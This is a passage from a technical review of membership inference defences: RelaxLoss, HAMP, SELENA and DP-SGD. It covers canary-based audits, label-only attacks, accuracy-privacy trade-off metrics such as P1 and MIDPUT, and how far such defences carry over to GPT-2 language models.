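| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 88% accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
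| DP-SGD, pushed towards 92% accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

Aerni and colleagues used mislabelled images as canaries for RelaxLoss and HAMP, and mislabelled images with duplicates for SELENA. For DP-SGD, they tried mislabelled images, ImageNet photographs and uniform images, and reported the results for whichever type leaked most.

Results on ordinary members do not reliably predict how the defences rank on canaries. RelaxLoss and HAMP look equally private on ordinary members, but RelaxLoss exposes more than twice as many canaries as HAMP. Another audited defence trains its final model only on synthetic images. Its figure on ordinary members was 1.3%, lower than that of any other defence except the most private DP-SGD model, but its figure on canaries was 72.2%.

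### Why RelaxLoss exposes mislabelled images

Aerni and colleagues attacked RelaxLoss with standard LiRA, using shadow models trained with the same target loss. They used this attack for both RelaxLoss figures, so the increase from 2.2% to 74.1% comes from the choice of records. Chen and colleagues had also tried shadow models trained with RelaxLoss, but they measured average success on ordinary records.

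Suppose a photograph of a cat has the wrong label "truck". A model that was not trained on it might give "truck" a probability of 0.002, which is a loss of 6.2. A RelaxLoss model that was trained on it might give "truck" a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 0.69. That is close to the audit's target loss of 0.59 and looks unremarkable in a histogram of member losses. But LiRA's score for the photograph has risen from −6.2 to 0, a gap that would be easy to detect unless the score varied greatly between training runs. An undefended model might push the loss down to 0.01, but the larger gap would hardly help the attacker.

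To hide the photograph, the defence would have to leave the photograph's loss near 6.2. RelaxLoss controls only the batch average, and in a batch of 128 records, one loss of 6.2 adds only 0.05 to that average. Whenever the average is at or above the target, the trainer takes an ordinary descent step, which tends to act most strongly on records with high losses. The average can therefore stay at its target while the model memorises the wrong label.

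RelaxLoss hid about a quarter of the canaries and reduced the TPR on ordinary members to a sixth of the undefended model's. Its test accuracy was almost six percentage points lower than the undefended model's, but the two models also differed in data augmentation. Aerni and colleagues followed the original RelaxLoss recipe, which has none, and trained their undefended model with random flips and shifts.

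### Masked confidence and label-only attacks

Testing HAMP required a different attack because HAMP randomises the probabilities that users see. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* calls this confidence masking, which means disguising the membership signal in a model's probabilities while barely changing its predicted labels. Confidence masking, which MemGuard also uses, can't stop an attacker who relies only on the labels.

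A single label tells the attacker only whether the prediction is correct. To learn more, the attacker can alter the record and see how much it has to change before the label flips. In a two-class logistic regression with weights w, the distance from a correctly classified record to the decision boundary is

log(p/(1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where p is the probability of the true class. The numerator is LiRA's score, and ‖w‖ is the same for every record, so measuring the distance recovers the information that masking was meant to hide. For deep networks the relationship is only approximate, but it works well in practice. On CIFAR-10, a label-only attack that searched for the boundary needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the best attack based on probabilities.

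For non-image records, the attacker can flip random features and count how often the predicted label stays the same. The figures below are attack accuracies, and the label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record.

| Dataset | Probability-based attack, undefended | Probability-based attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
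| Purchase100 | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |

Limiting the number of queries would offer little protection, since an attacker can open several accounts. Even with fewer than 100 queries per image, the attacks were about four percentage points more accurate than inferring membership from whether the model's prediction was correct.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* also proposes a way to spot masking. If a probability-based attack does much worse than the simple correctness check, the defence has probably hidden the signal instead of removing it. Adversarial regularisation fits this pattern. At one setting, a probability-based attack came within three points of chance, but label-only attacks did much better because the gap between training and test accuracy had hardly shrunk. RelaxLoss's original results look similar, but badly placed thresholds were the cause. Aerni and colleagues saw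 no obvious masking in RelaxLoss, so they didn't design an attack specifically for it.

*OSLO* (2024) notes that early label-only attacks usually need many queries and struggle to reach a high true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). Aerni and colleagues got around the low-FPR problem by judging each image against shadow models, as LiRA does. They queried the model on 18 shifted or flipped copies of the image and recorded whether it classified each one correctly. They then trained a small classifier on the shadow models' results to predict membership from which copies were classified correctly.

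This attack found almost three times as many ordinary members as LiRA, which found 2.1%. It also found 28.5% of canaries, over ten percentage points more than LiRA. The increase in HAMP's row therefore comes partly from the better attack and partly from the canaries.

HAMP's output step also explains most of its lead over RelaxLoss. When Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on HAMP's real probabilities, before the output step, the TPR on canaries was above 57%, more than twice the label-only figure. An attacker with a copy of the weights could run the same attack. The training labels in this test were extremely soft, giving the assigned class a probability of about 0.11 and each of the other nine about 0.099. The shadow models had learned from equally soft labels, so the attacker knew what score to expect and could detect the canaries despite the model's low confidence.

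### Near-duplicates and SELENA

SELENA's student learns about each record from teachers that never trained on it. This works well for isolated images with wrong labels. With mislabelled canaries alone, the TPR was 13.8%, about twice the rate for ordinary members.

SELENA's weakness is that a record can influence the labels of similar records. Suppose the training set contains a cat photograph labelled "truck" and a near-duplicate labelled "cat". SELENA labels the near-duplicate using teachers that were not trained on it, but some of those teachers were trained on the "truck" version. They may give the near-duplicate a higher "truck" probability, which the student then learns.

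Aerni and colleagues built 250 pairs of identical images and mislabelled one image in each pair. They included each image in training independently with a probability of one half, and measured the attack only on the mislabelled images. The true positive rate was 52.7%, close to half because the leak mainly occurs when the other image in the pair is also in the training data.

They also attacked the teachers directly. Querying the teachers on the audited record worked no better than guessing, as Tang and colleagues had proved, but querying them on the record's nearest neighbour in the training data worked about as well as attacking the student.

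Aerni and colleagues found several such pairs in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembled another bird labelled "airplane", although Tang and colleagues had considered them unlikely in practice. In a harsher test, they trained every model on a second copy of each canary with the same wrong label, and the TPR reached 99.7%. They found no natural pairs with matching wrong labels in CIFAR-10, and they acknowledge that this scenario is closer to an attacker planting data than to an accident.

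### DP-SGD without a useful guarantee

The DP-SGD model tuned for 88% accuracy had a privacy budget ε of about 3,558. Its formal guarantee therefore allows one record to multiply the probability of a training outcome by up to e^3558, which is no restriction in practice. The model tuned for 91% accuracy had an ε of about 180 million. Yet the two models exposed only 2.7% and 9.5% of canaries, respectively.

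One reason is that the budget has to hold against a much stronger attacker than the one in the audit, even if that attacker sees every noisy update and the data are the worst possible. At the 88% setting, a record can add a vector of length at most 1 to the summed gradient at each step, and the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker who knew the record's gradient and everything else about that step could detect the record shifting the sum by up to five standard deviations. The attacker in the audit sees only the final model, after nearly 5,000 steps, each with fresh noise.

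Clipping probably contributes to the protection too, especially for canaries. A mislabelled image tends to have a large gradient until the model fits its wrong label, so in ordinary training it can outweigh many easy images. Clipping removes much of that extra influence. At the 91% setting, the noise is 32 times smaller relative to a record's maximum contribution, so clipping may provide more of the protection there. Aerni and colleagues did not test clipping and noise separately, and they describe the theory of DP-SGD's behaviour on natural data as an open question.

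At about 88% accuracy, RelaxLoss exposed 27 times as many canaries as DP-SGD, and HAMP exposed about ten times as many. DP-SGD also leaked less on ordinary members at this accuracy (0.7%, compared with 2.2% for RelaxLoss and 2.1% for HAMP), so its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of canaries.

The comparison favours DP-SGD in one respect. Aerni and colleagues gave it recent improvements, such as averaging each record's gradient over eight augmented copies and averaging the weights during training. They left RelaxLoss and HAMP with their original recipes, which use no augmentation. Adding augmentation might raise RelaxLoss's accuracy and so allow a higher target loss. Finding out how much of DP-SGD's lead comes from clipping and noise would require testing that combination.

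DP-SGD is no longer the best defence at higher accuracy. When Aerni and colleagues aimed for 92% accuracy with it, it reached 91.8% and exposed 63.2% of canaries. SELENA was about one point more accurate and exposed fewer of its own canaries. Aerni and colleagues consider neither defence suitable for critical uses.

### Later tests

Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr (2025) retested several defences while developing DIFFENCE, which regenerates each image with a diffusion model before classifying it. The table gives ResNet-18 results averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

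| Defence | Change in test accuracy, points | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.791 |
| HAMP | −0.2 | 0.790 |
| RelaxLoss | +1.0 | 0.758 |
| SELENA | −2.1 | 0.622 |
| Adversarial regularisation | −5.5 | 0.613 |
| DP-SGD | −9.1 | 0.566 |

RelaxLoss and HAMP gave little protection even on average. Peng and colleagues chose settings that matched the undefended model's accuracy, and report that these settings sometimes made privacy worse than no defence. With the settings from the original RelaxLoss paper, the AUC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.724 to 0.595, and checking whether the model's prediction was correct became the most accurate attack. RelaxLoss's protection therefore depends heavily on how the defender tunes it.

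Peng and colleagues had a rival method to promote, but like Aerni and colleagues, they found that RelaxLoss and HAMP protect less than their developers reported. Their results don't settle the question about exposed records, because the main measure is an average, the tests exclude label-only attacks, and LiRA was run only on SVHN. Their DP-SGD followed the original recipe, so its nine-point drop in accuracy is not comparable with those of the tuned models in the audit.

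Dodd and colleagues ran LiRA on RelaxLoss models in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, but they give no TPRs for the individual models, so their results don't settle the question either. No later study appears to have repeated the canary audit on RelaxLoss or extended it to convex-concave loss.

### How far the audit's results extend

The audit covers only CIFAR-10, and Aerni and colleagues do not claim that their attacks or canaries are the strongest possible. A better attack could find more of the canaries. But in other respects, the attacker in the audit has more advantages than a real one usually would.

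The attacker in the audit has 63 shadow models that share almost all of the target's training data. Aerni and colleagues checked the effect of that shared data and found it negligible, but the number of models can matter a lot. Dodd and colleagues cite an earlier result in which LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.01%, fell from 2.83% with 254 shadow models to 0.76% with four. Jebreel and colleagues report that with two, LiRA is close to guessing. An attacker who can train only a few models could instead use RMIA, which compares the evidence for a record with that for random other records and needs only one to four models to match LiRA in some cases.

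The audit also uses the canaries' true membership to set its threshold, and half of the canaries are members. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues object to both practices in earlier tests of LiRA. Their objection limits what we can infer from the audit about how often a real accusation would be right. It matters less for comparing defences, since Aerni and colleagues applied the same procedure to all of them.

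Canaries may also be more vulnerable than any record in the developer's own data. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes attacks on canaries, which stand in for the most vulnerable of all possible records, from attacks on the actual training records. A hospital that checks its labels carefully might have no records like a mislabelled canary, such as a cat labelled "truck", though it would probably still have unusual patients.

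Aerni and colleagues showed that, for undefended models, the most exposed natural image was about as easy to identify as the canaries. They didn't train thousands of models with RelaxLoss, HAMP or SELENA to check whether this also holds for those defences. The 74.1% for RelaxLoss was measured on images with random wrong labels, so it is only an estimate for the most exposed natural image.

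## What happens to test accuracy, and how is it weighed against privacy?

A defence can raise test accuracy when the undefended model is badly overfitted. As the undefended model improves or the defence gets stronger, the gain tends to shrink and then turn into a loss. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because some of the training records that attackers identify most easily are also the model's only source of information about rare cases.

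### Gains over a weak baseline

RelaxLoss raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.5% to 73.8% in a network that Chen and colleagues trained on only 12,000 images, without data augmentation. With so few images, a network can lower its training loss by learning details such as the exact background of one photograph. Learning such details can cause errors on new photographs, so any method that prevents this may raise test accuracy.

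DP-SGD usually lowers accuracy, but Chen and colleagues found that adding a little noise gave both a lower attack AUC and higher accuracy on Texas100 and Purchase100. Accuracy soon dropped as they added more. They suggest that RelaxLoss helps by softening the boundaries between classes, but they observed this only on toy data.

Ordinary techniques can improve such a baseline much more. The anti-overfitting CIFAR-10 model of Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues reached 94.1%, using a different network, 25,000 training images and strong augmentation. Chen and colleagues did add random crops and flips in one CIFAR-100 experiment, and report that RelaxLoss still improved both accuracy and privacy.

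The next table lists RelaxLoss results in order of the model's accuracy without the defence. The AlexNet and DistilBERT results come from *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (Forough and Haddadi, 2026). ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and SST-2 is a set of sentences that express a positive or negative opinion.

| Dataset and model | Target loss | Undefended accuracy | RelaxLoss accuracy |
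|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1.0 | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.5 | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet-10, AlexNet | 0.5 | 79.6% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, independent re-implementation | 0.5 | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, independent re-implementation | 1.0 | 84.1% | 79.6% |
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.5 | 86.4% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10, canary audit | 0.59 | 94.1% | 88.6% |

The only clear gain in test accuracy is on the weakest baseline. The comparison is rough because the networks and targets differ, and because the audit used augmentation for its undefended model but not for RelaxLoss. Peng and colleagues found an average gain of one point on other networks, but with settings chosen to preserve accuracy, which gave little protection.

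### What happens as the defence gets stronger

In the re-implementation, doubling the target loss from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the drop in test accuracy from 0.8 points to 4.5. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between training and test accuracy shrank steadily as they raised the target, but test accuracy improved only at moderate values. Convex-concave loss has a similar limit, since Liu and colleagues' models underfit when the mixing weight was small.

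The same target loss restricts a model more when there are fewer classes. A model that guesses uniformly among C classes has a loss of log C, which is 4.61 with a hundred classes, 2.30 with ten and 0.69 with two. A target of 0.5 is therefore 22% of the loss from uniform guessing on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but 72% on SST-2, which has two.

RelaxLoss's flattening step also does nothing when there are only two classes. The single wrong class already holds all the remaining probability, so the soft label equals the current prediction and the gradient is zero. This could help explain why accuracy fell on SST-2, though Forough and Haddadi did not test this explanation.

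### Why hiding rare records costs accuracy

An attacker can infer membership by checking whether the model's prediction is correct, so a defence can hide members only by keeping training accuracy close to test accuracy. If a model has a test accuracy of 90%, keeping every attack's advantage below 0.02 requires it to misclassify at least 8% of its training records. This doesn't reduce accuracy on new data if the misclassified records have wrong labels, but it can reduce it a great deal if they include the only example of a rare but real pattern.

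*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) describes a population as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as cats seen from below or cats behind a net. A few are common, and a long tail of others is rare. A rare subpopulation may appear only once in the training set, so the model has to learn its label from that one record.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 photographs in ten classes, drawn at random from a population in which 2,000 rare subpopulations each make up one photograph in 10,000, or a fifth of the population in total. On average, about 736 of these subpopulations appear exactly once in the training set. Assume that a model that memorises the label of a subpopulation's only example classifies the rest of that subpopulation correctly, and that a model that doesn't is right one time in ten. The 736 subpopulations make up 7.4% of future photographs, so a model that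 doesn't memorise their single examples loses 6.6 percentage points of test accuracy.

Feldman's general result has the same form. Compared with the best possible learner, the extra error is at least

τ × k

where k is the expected number of lone examples that the model gets wrong and τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In the example, τ is 1/10,000 and k is 662.

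Memorisation helps much less if each subpopulation in the tail is rarer. Suppose the same fifth of the population consists of 200,000 subpopulations, each making up one photograph in a million. The training set then contains about 1,980 lone examples, but learning all of them adds less than 0.2 percentage points to test accuracy. A learner can't tell from a single unusual cat photograph whether more like it will follow. If enough of the tail is useful, the learner is most accurate when it fits every lone example, including those that turn out not to help.

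Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Their memorisation score for a record is the probability that a model trained on it classifies it correctly, minus that probability for a model trained without it. An attack that answers "member" when the prediction is correct has an advantage on that record equal to this score. A defence that limits every attack's advantage on a record to 0.1 must therefore limit its memorisation score to 0.1. In the worked example, a model trained with such a defence could classify at most 20% of the lone examples correctly, and would lose about 5.9 of the 6.6 points.

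To estimate the scores, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models on random subsets of the data. They then removed 964 CIFAR-100 training images that the network had memorised and that strongly affected its predictions on particular test images. Test accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as when they removed 11,000 random images. Many of the matched training and test images were near-duplicates, so the drop partly reflects how the dataset was collected and may overstate the value of memorisation elsewhere.

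The argument assumes that the subpopulations are unrelated, so a model can learn about strange cats only from other strange cats. Pretraining weakens this assumption, because features learned from other images can make a strange cat resemble an ordinary one. This may be why Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found both higher accuracy and less leakage with transfer learning.

The argument also concerns labels, not confidence. A model trained with RelaxLoss can label a lone example correctly while giving that label a lower probability. This preserves accuracy but leaves the record exposed to an attacker who checks correctness or uses LiRA. MIST came closer to concealing membership, because its model learned little more about the most exposed records than it would have without training on them. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, but the concealment itself may have reduced accuracy more,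 since averaging and mixup had raised it.

### Who loses accuracy

Overall accuracy can stay the same while accuracy for a small group of records falls sharply. In Purchase100, the rarest of the hundred classes makes up about 0.05% of records, or about 20 of the 39,465 that Chen and colleagues used for training. A defended model could misclassify every record in that class and lose only about 0.05 percentage points of overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues published the attack AUC for the most exposed classes but no accuracy by class, so their finding that overall Purchase100 accuracy stayed at 89.1% doesn't rule this out.

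RelaxLoss can allow accuracy on rare groups to fall because it controls only a batch's average loss. If a batch of 128 records contains 10 from rare groups with a loss of 3.0 and 118 others with a loss of 0.29, the average is 0.5. This meets a target of 0.5, but the typical true-class probability is 0.05 for the rare records and 0.75 for the others. Convex-concave loss also pushes the model less hard to fit uncertain records, many of which may come from rare groups.

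The best evidence that these defences reduce accuracy unequally concerns DP-SGD. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for under-represented classes and groups. In one experiment, a model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. Records from small groups tend to keep large gradients for longer, so clipping removes more of their influence, and the added noise more easily obscures what remains.

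RelaxLoss and convex-concave loss neither clip gradients nor add noise, so this result may not carry over to them. Feldman's argument still implies that any defence that really hides lone examples will reduce accuracy unevenly, because accuracy drops on the subpopulations those examples represent. A developer can check for this by measuring accuracy for each class and known group, with enough test records in each to detect a change.

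### Probabilities that no longer match accuracy

Many users need a model's probabilities as well as its labels. A clinic might send a scan to a specialist whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

At a mean training loss of 1.0, the geometric mean of the true-class probabilities is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class 0.37 and each other class 0.07 on every record. All its predictions are correct, but its confidence is always 37%, so the clinic would send every scan to a specialist. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a target loss of 1.0, and it was still more accurate than the undefended network.

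A mild defence may improve the predicted probabilities on unseen records, because ordinary networks are often overconfident. In the independent re-implementation, a target of 0.5 barely changed the mean non-member loss but cut its variance by more than four-fifths, which suggests fewer confident mistakes. With a target of 1.0, the geometric mean of the true-class probabilities on non-members fell to 0.34, from 0.47 without the defence. These figures don't measure calibration directly, because they also depend on accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe RelaxLoss's low confidence near class boundaries as well calibrated, but only in their toy experiment.

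After training, the developer can correct uniform underconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one constant before the model converts them to probabilities. With a constant of 0.5, the prediction of 0.37 becomes 0.76 and the label stays the same. This should not weaken the defence against an adaptive attacker, who can reverse the scaling if they know the constant and see all the probabilities.

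Test accuracy doesn't measure damage to a model's confidence scores, and temperature scaling can't always repair that damage. If a defence has removed the differences between easy and hard cases, temperature scaling can't restore them. It also can't repair the probabilities HAMP releases, because HAMP replaces the model's real confidence with values from a random input.

### Trade-off curves and matched accuracy

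The most informative way to compare defences is to run each one at several strengths and plot attack success against test accuracy. One defence is clearly better if it leaks less at every level of test accuracy. The curves often cross, as Chen and colleagues found for label smoothing and RelaxLoss on Purchase100. The better choice then depends on how much leakage the developer will accept.

To compare defences at matched accuracy, the evaluator sets a minimum accuracy and picks each defence's most private setting above it, which reduces each curve to one point. Aerni and colleagues set the minimum at 88% on CIFAR-10, while Liu and colleagues used the accuracy of their undefended model. If the undefended model is badly overfitted, its accuracy is a low minimum, and strong settings can meet it even if they would reduce the accuracy of a better model.

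### The P1 score

Liu and colleagues also combined accuracy and privacy in the P1 score, which they took from a 2021 paper by Paul, Cao and colleagues on diagnosing eye disease. It is the harmonic mean of test accuracy and one minus the attack advantage:

P1 = 2 × Acc × (1 − Adv) / (Acc + 1 − Adv)

A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and an attack advantage of 0.20 scores 0.800, and one with an accuracy of 0.70 and an advantage of 0.10 scores almost the same, 0.788. Yet the second model makes 50% more mistakes, and the attack on it has half the advantage. A hospital and a photo-sorting service probably wouldn't both consider the two models equally good.

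The weight the score gives to privacy relative to accuracy also varies between models. For small changes, a one-point gain in accuracy offsets an increase of ((1 − Adv)/Acc)² points in advantage.

| Accuracy | Attack advantage | P1 | Points of advantage worth one point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.788 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.643 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.735 | 0.4 |

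On a hard task with low accuracy, P1 therefore gives a lot of weight to accuracy gains, even if the records are very sensitive. It also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of attack with the same advantage. An attack that identifies 20% of members and wrongly flags no non-members has an advantage of 0.20, as does one that identifies 60% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members. Both give the same P1, although the first lets the attacker be certain about a fifth of the members.

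### The MIDPUT measure

Forough and Haddadi propose a different score, MIDPUT (Membership Inference Defense Privacy-Utility Trade-off):

MIDPUT = average fall in attack accuracy − fall in test accuracy

The average covers all the attacks in the evaluation, and a higher score is better. One point of test accuracy always counts as much as one point of attack accuracy, which is two points of attack advantage. The next table gives the scores of four defences, recalculated from the reported accuracies.

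| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy change, MIDPUT | ImageNet-10: accuracy change, MIDPUT | SST-2: accuracy change, MIDPUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | −3.0 points, 0.024 | −6.4 points, −0.024 | −15.4 points, −0.116 |
| RelaxLoss | +0.2 points, 0.056 | −3.1 points, 0.010 | −2.4 points, 0.014 |
| SELENA | −2.0 points, 0.073 | −11.5 points, −0.043 | +1.7 points, 0.027 |
| HAMP | −4.5 points, 0.076 | −13.7 points, −0.062 | +2.7 points, 0.071 |

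HAMP's published score of 0.067 on CIFAR-10 does not match the accuracies. The corrected score puts HAMP ahead of SELENA, but the difference of 0.003 is too small to show which is better. Ranking them by a single score hides how close they are.

The score also depends on how much the undefended model leaked. Suppose two defences leave test accuracy unchanged. One that cuts attack accuracy from 90% to 70% has a MIDPUT of 0.20, although it leaves most members at risk. Another that cuts it from 60% to 50% stops the attack completely but scores only 0.10. Averaging over attacks is also a problem, because it gives weak attacks as much weight as strong ones, whereas a real attacker would choose the strongest. Forough and Haddadi themselves warn that the overall score is not a worst-case guarantee and recommend judging security by the results for individual attacks.

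No score can correct for weak attacks. In these tests, all six attacks on HAMP's CIFAR-10 model were exactly 50% accurate, which suggests that each attack labelled every record the same way. The confidence attack labelled a record a member only if the model's confidence was above 90%, and HAMP's softened outputs may never reach that level. The LiRA attack used only three shadow models, all trained without the defence. HAMP's high scores on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 may therefore reflect attack thresholds that didn't suit it, as happened in the main tests of RelaxLoss.

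### Choosing settings on the reported data

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing RelaxLoss's target loss on a validation set. For their main results, however, they chose it using the same test accuracies and attack results they reported. Liu and colleagues also describe tuning on a validation set, but they chose the setting in their main CIFAR-10 example by its test accuracy and attack advantage.

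Choosing a setting and reporting its results on the same data favours settings that scored well by chance. If nine settings are equally accurate and chance shifts each measured accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest measurement will be about 0.6 points too high on average. Picking the setting with the lowest measured attack success also makes a defence look more private than it is. The bias grows with the number of settings tried. Liu and colleagues tried nine mixing weights for each version of their own loss, eight targets for RelaxLoss and six weights for adversarial regularisation.

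RelaxLoss's 3.3-point gain on the CIFAR-10 ResNet is too large for this bias to explain. Its gain on CH-MNIST, from 77.1% to 78.4%, is less certain. The test set had only 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, as large as the gain. Evaluators can avoid the bias by choosing settings on validation records and then measuring accuracy and leakage once on fresh records, ideally with several random seeds.

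### Is the sacrifice warranted?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* that developers may be giving up accuracy to stop attacks that threaten few people. They reviewed 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set five conditions that must all hold before an attack is a real threat.

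| Condition | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The data cover a whole population, confidential values are unique, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered its whole population |
| No overfitting | Training accuracy is at most 10 points above test accuracy | Met in 10 of the 37 cases with enough information |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy is within 5% of the best published result | Met in 12 of the 50 cases with enough information |
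| Reliable attack | Precision is at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member | Met in 16 of 61 cases |
| Feasible attack | The attack does not need several extra models or other heavy computation | 8 of the 13 attacks had a high cost |

No attack met the last four conditions together. The first condition rests on what Jebreel and colleagues call a paradox. If the training data cover only part of a population, someone outside the data may match what the attacker knows about the target, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover everyone, membership is no secret. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that the accuracy loss from defences is out of proportion to the threat, and note that in healthcare even a 1% drop in performance can matter, especially for rare diseases.

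They mainly criticise differential privacy and other methods that add noise. They favour ordinary techniques against overfitting, which can reduce leakage with little or no loss of accuracy. Their case against a loss-reshaping defence is therefore strongest when the defence lowers the accuracy of a model that is already well trained.

Several of their conditions describe past experiments more than they limit future attackers. Researchers mostly attacked overfitted models, but this doesn't show that attacks fail on better ones. Later tests applied LiRA to the CIFAR-10 model trained to reduce overfitting. When one in a hundred candidates was a member, 80% of those flagged at LiRA's strictest threshold were members. That figure would be roughly 98% if one in ten candidates were members, which meets the review's standard for a reliable attack. The model's accuracy was 94.1%, slightly below the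 review's standard of about 94.5% for a competitive model.

The condition on compute is also strict. Any attack that needs two or more extra models counts as computationally demanding, but Carlini and colleagues' 256 CIFAR-10 shadow models, at six minutes each, would take only about 26 hours to train one after another. The objection to training extra models is much more convincing when each model costs millions to train.

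The paradox is weaker when membership itself is the secret. Jebreel and colleagues accept that being in an addiction treatment programme's data can reveal something sensitive without any further attribute. Such a dataset can expose a patient even if it doesn't cover all patients, provided the attacker's record is unlikely to belong to someone else. A few facts about age and address could plausibly match another person, but a full medical scan is much less likely to. An attacker who has the scan may already know the diagnosis, though, so the threat is greatest when the record identifies the person but doesn't reveal why they were in the dataset.

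Aerni and colleagues judge privacy by the risk to each individual. If an attacker can confidently infer someone's membership in the training data, that person is not helped by the model protecting 99.9% of the others. On this view, a low average attack success rate cannot justify leaving one patient exposed, and a defence that lowers test accuracy may be warranted even if few people need it.

Feldman's argument shows why neither view settles how to weigh accuracy against privacy for rare cases. A patient with a rare disease may be the easiest to identify from a diagnostic model, but the model may need to have memorised that patient's record to diagnose the next patient with the disease. Protecting the first patient can therefore harm the second, and neither P1 nor MIDPUT distinguishes between the two.

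As an alternative to noise, Jebreel and colleagues suggest targeted changes to the data, such as training on a sample of the population or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones. These leave ordinary records alone, which should limit the effect on overall accuracy. But they can remove or blur the lone examples that Feldman argues are valuable, so developers need to test the resulting models on rare cases too.

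## Do these defences carry over to language models?

These defences carry over only in part. In the GPT-2 models measured so far, the member and non-member loss distributions have almost the same shape even without a defence, so methods that change the shape or spread offer little benefit. Fine-tuning on a small private dataset leaks far more than pretraining, and newer defences for fine-tuning act on single tokens or records. They perform well against average attacks, but attacks adapted to one of them undo much of its protection.

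### A loss for every token

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each token has its own cross-entropy loss, and the loss on a record is the sum or average over its tokens. The usual measure of utility is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token on held-out text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

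Averaging the loss over all the tokens in a text can hide memorisation. Suppose training on a 500-token letter lowers the loss by 1.0 on each of 20 tokens, such as those in a name and an account number, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average falls by only 0.04, which is tiny compared with the usual differences between letters. Attackers therefore often compare the loss with that of a reference model, which is any other model used to estimate how predictable the text is.

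RelaxLoss can lower a classifier's confidence without lowering its accuracy, but a language model that becomes less confident in the correct tokens on new text gets a worse perplexity, because perplexity is calculated from the probabilities of those tokens. The flattening step in RelaxLoss is also poorly suited to language. If the training text reads "the cat sat on the mat", flattening would push "sofa" and "photosynthesis" towards the same probability, even though "sofa" is a far more plausible ending.

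### Pretraining leaks little on average

Developers usually pretrain a large language model on each document about once, so it has few chances to memorise any of them. Most attacks on pretrained models do little better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether this was because the attacks were too weak. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on C4, a collection of web text, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models.

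Membership inference attacks on seven model sizes, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend with size. Each model was trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter. When the dataset was kept fixed instead, larger models leaked more.

Training on the same data repeatedly increased the leakage. The attack's AUC against a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Ten epochs raised the AUC against a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. At the lowest false positive rates, however, the attack sometimes found fewer members after the later epochs, so the AUC overstates the growth in confident identifications.

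LiRA was unreliable even for the texts it scored highest. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so random selection would have found about 500. Longer texts and texts used late in training tended to be easier to identify as members.

### Little variance for training to remove

In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of five sizes, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 524,000 C4 texts. For each text, they compared the variance of the loss among models trained on it with the variance among models not trained on it. The two variances were nearly equal at all five sizes, unlike in image classifiers, so LiRA's main signal is the difference in each text's mean loss between the two groups.

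Dodd and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that web text is repetitive, so other documents largely determine how the model treats a given passage, whether or not it trains on that exact copy. The second is that averaging over many tokens dilutes any signal that a few of them carry.

The pooled distributions already look like those of a heavily defended classifier. The statistic that measures the difference in shape was between 0.05 and 0.07 for the GPT-2 models and between 0.35 and 0.89 for undefended image classifiers. The lowest value RelaxLoss achieved on a classifier was 0.07. Convex-concave loss would help even less here, because member losses lack the narrow spread it is meant to widen.

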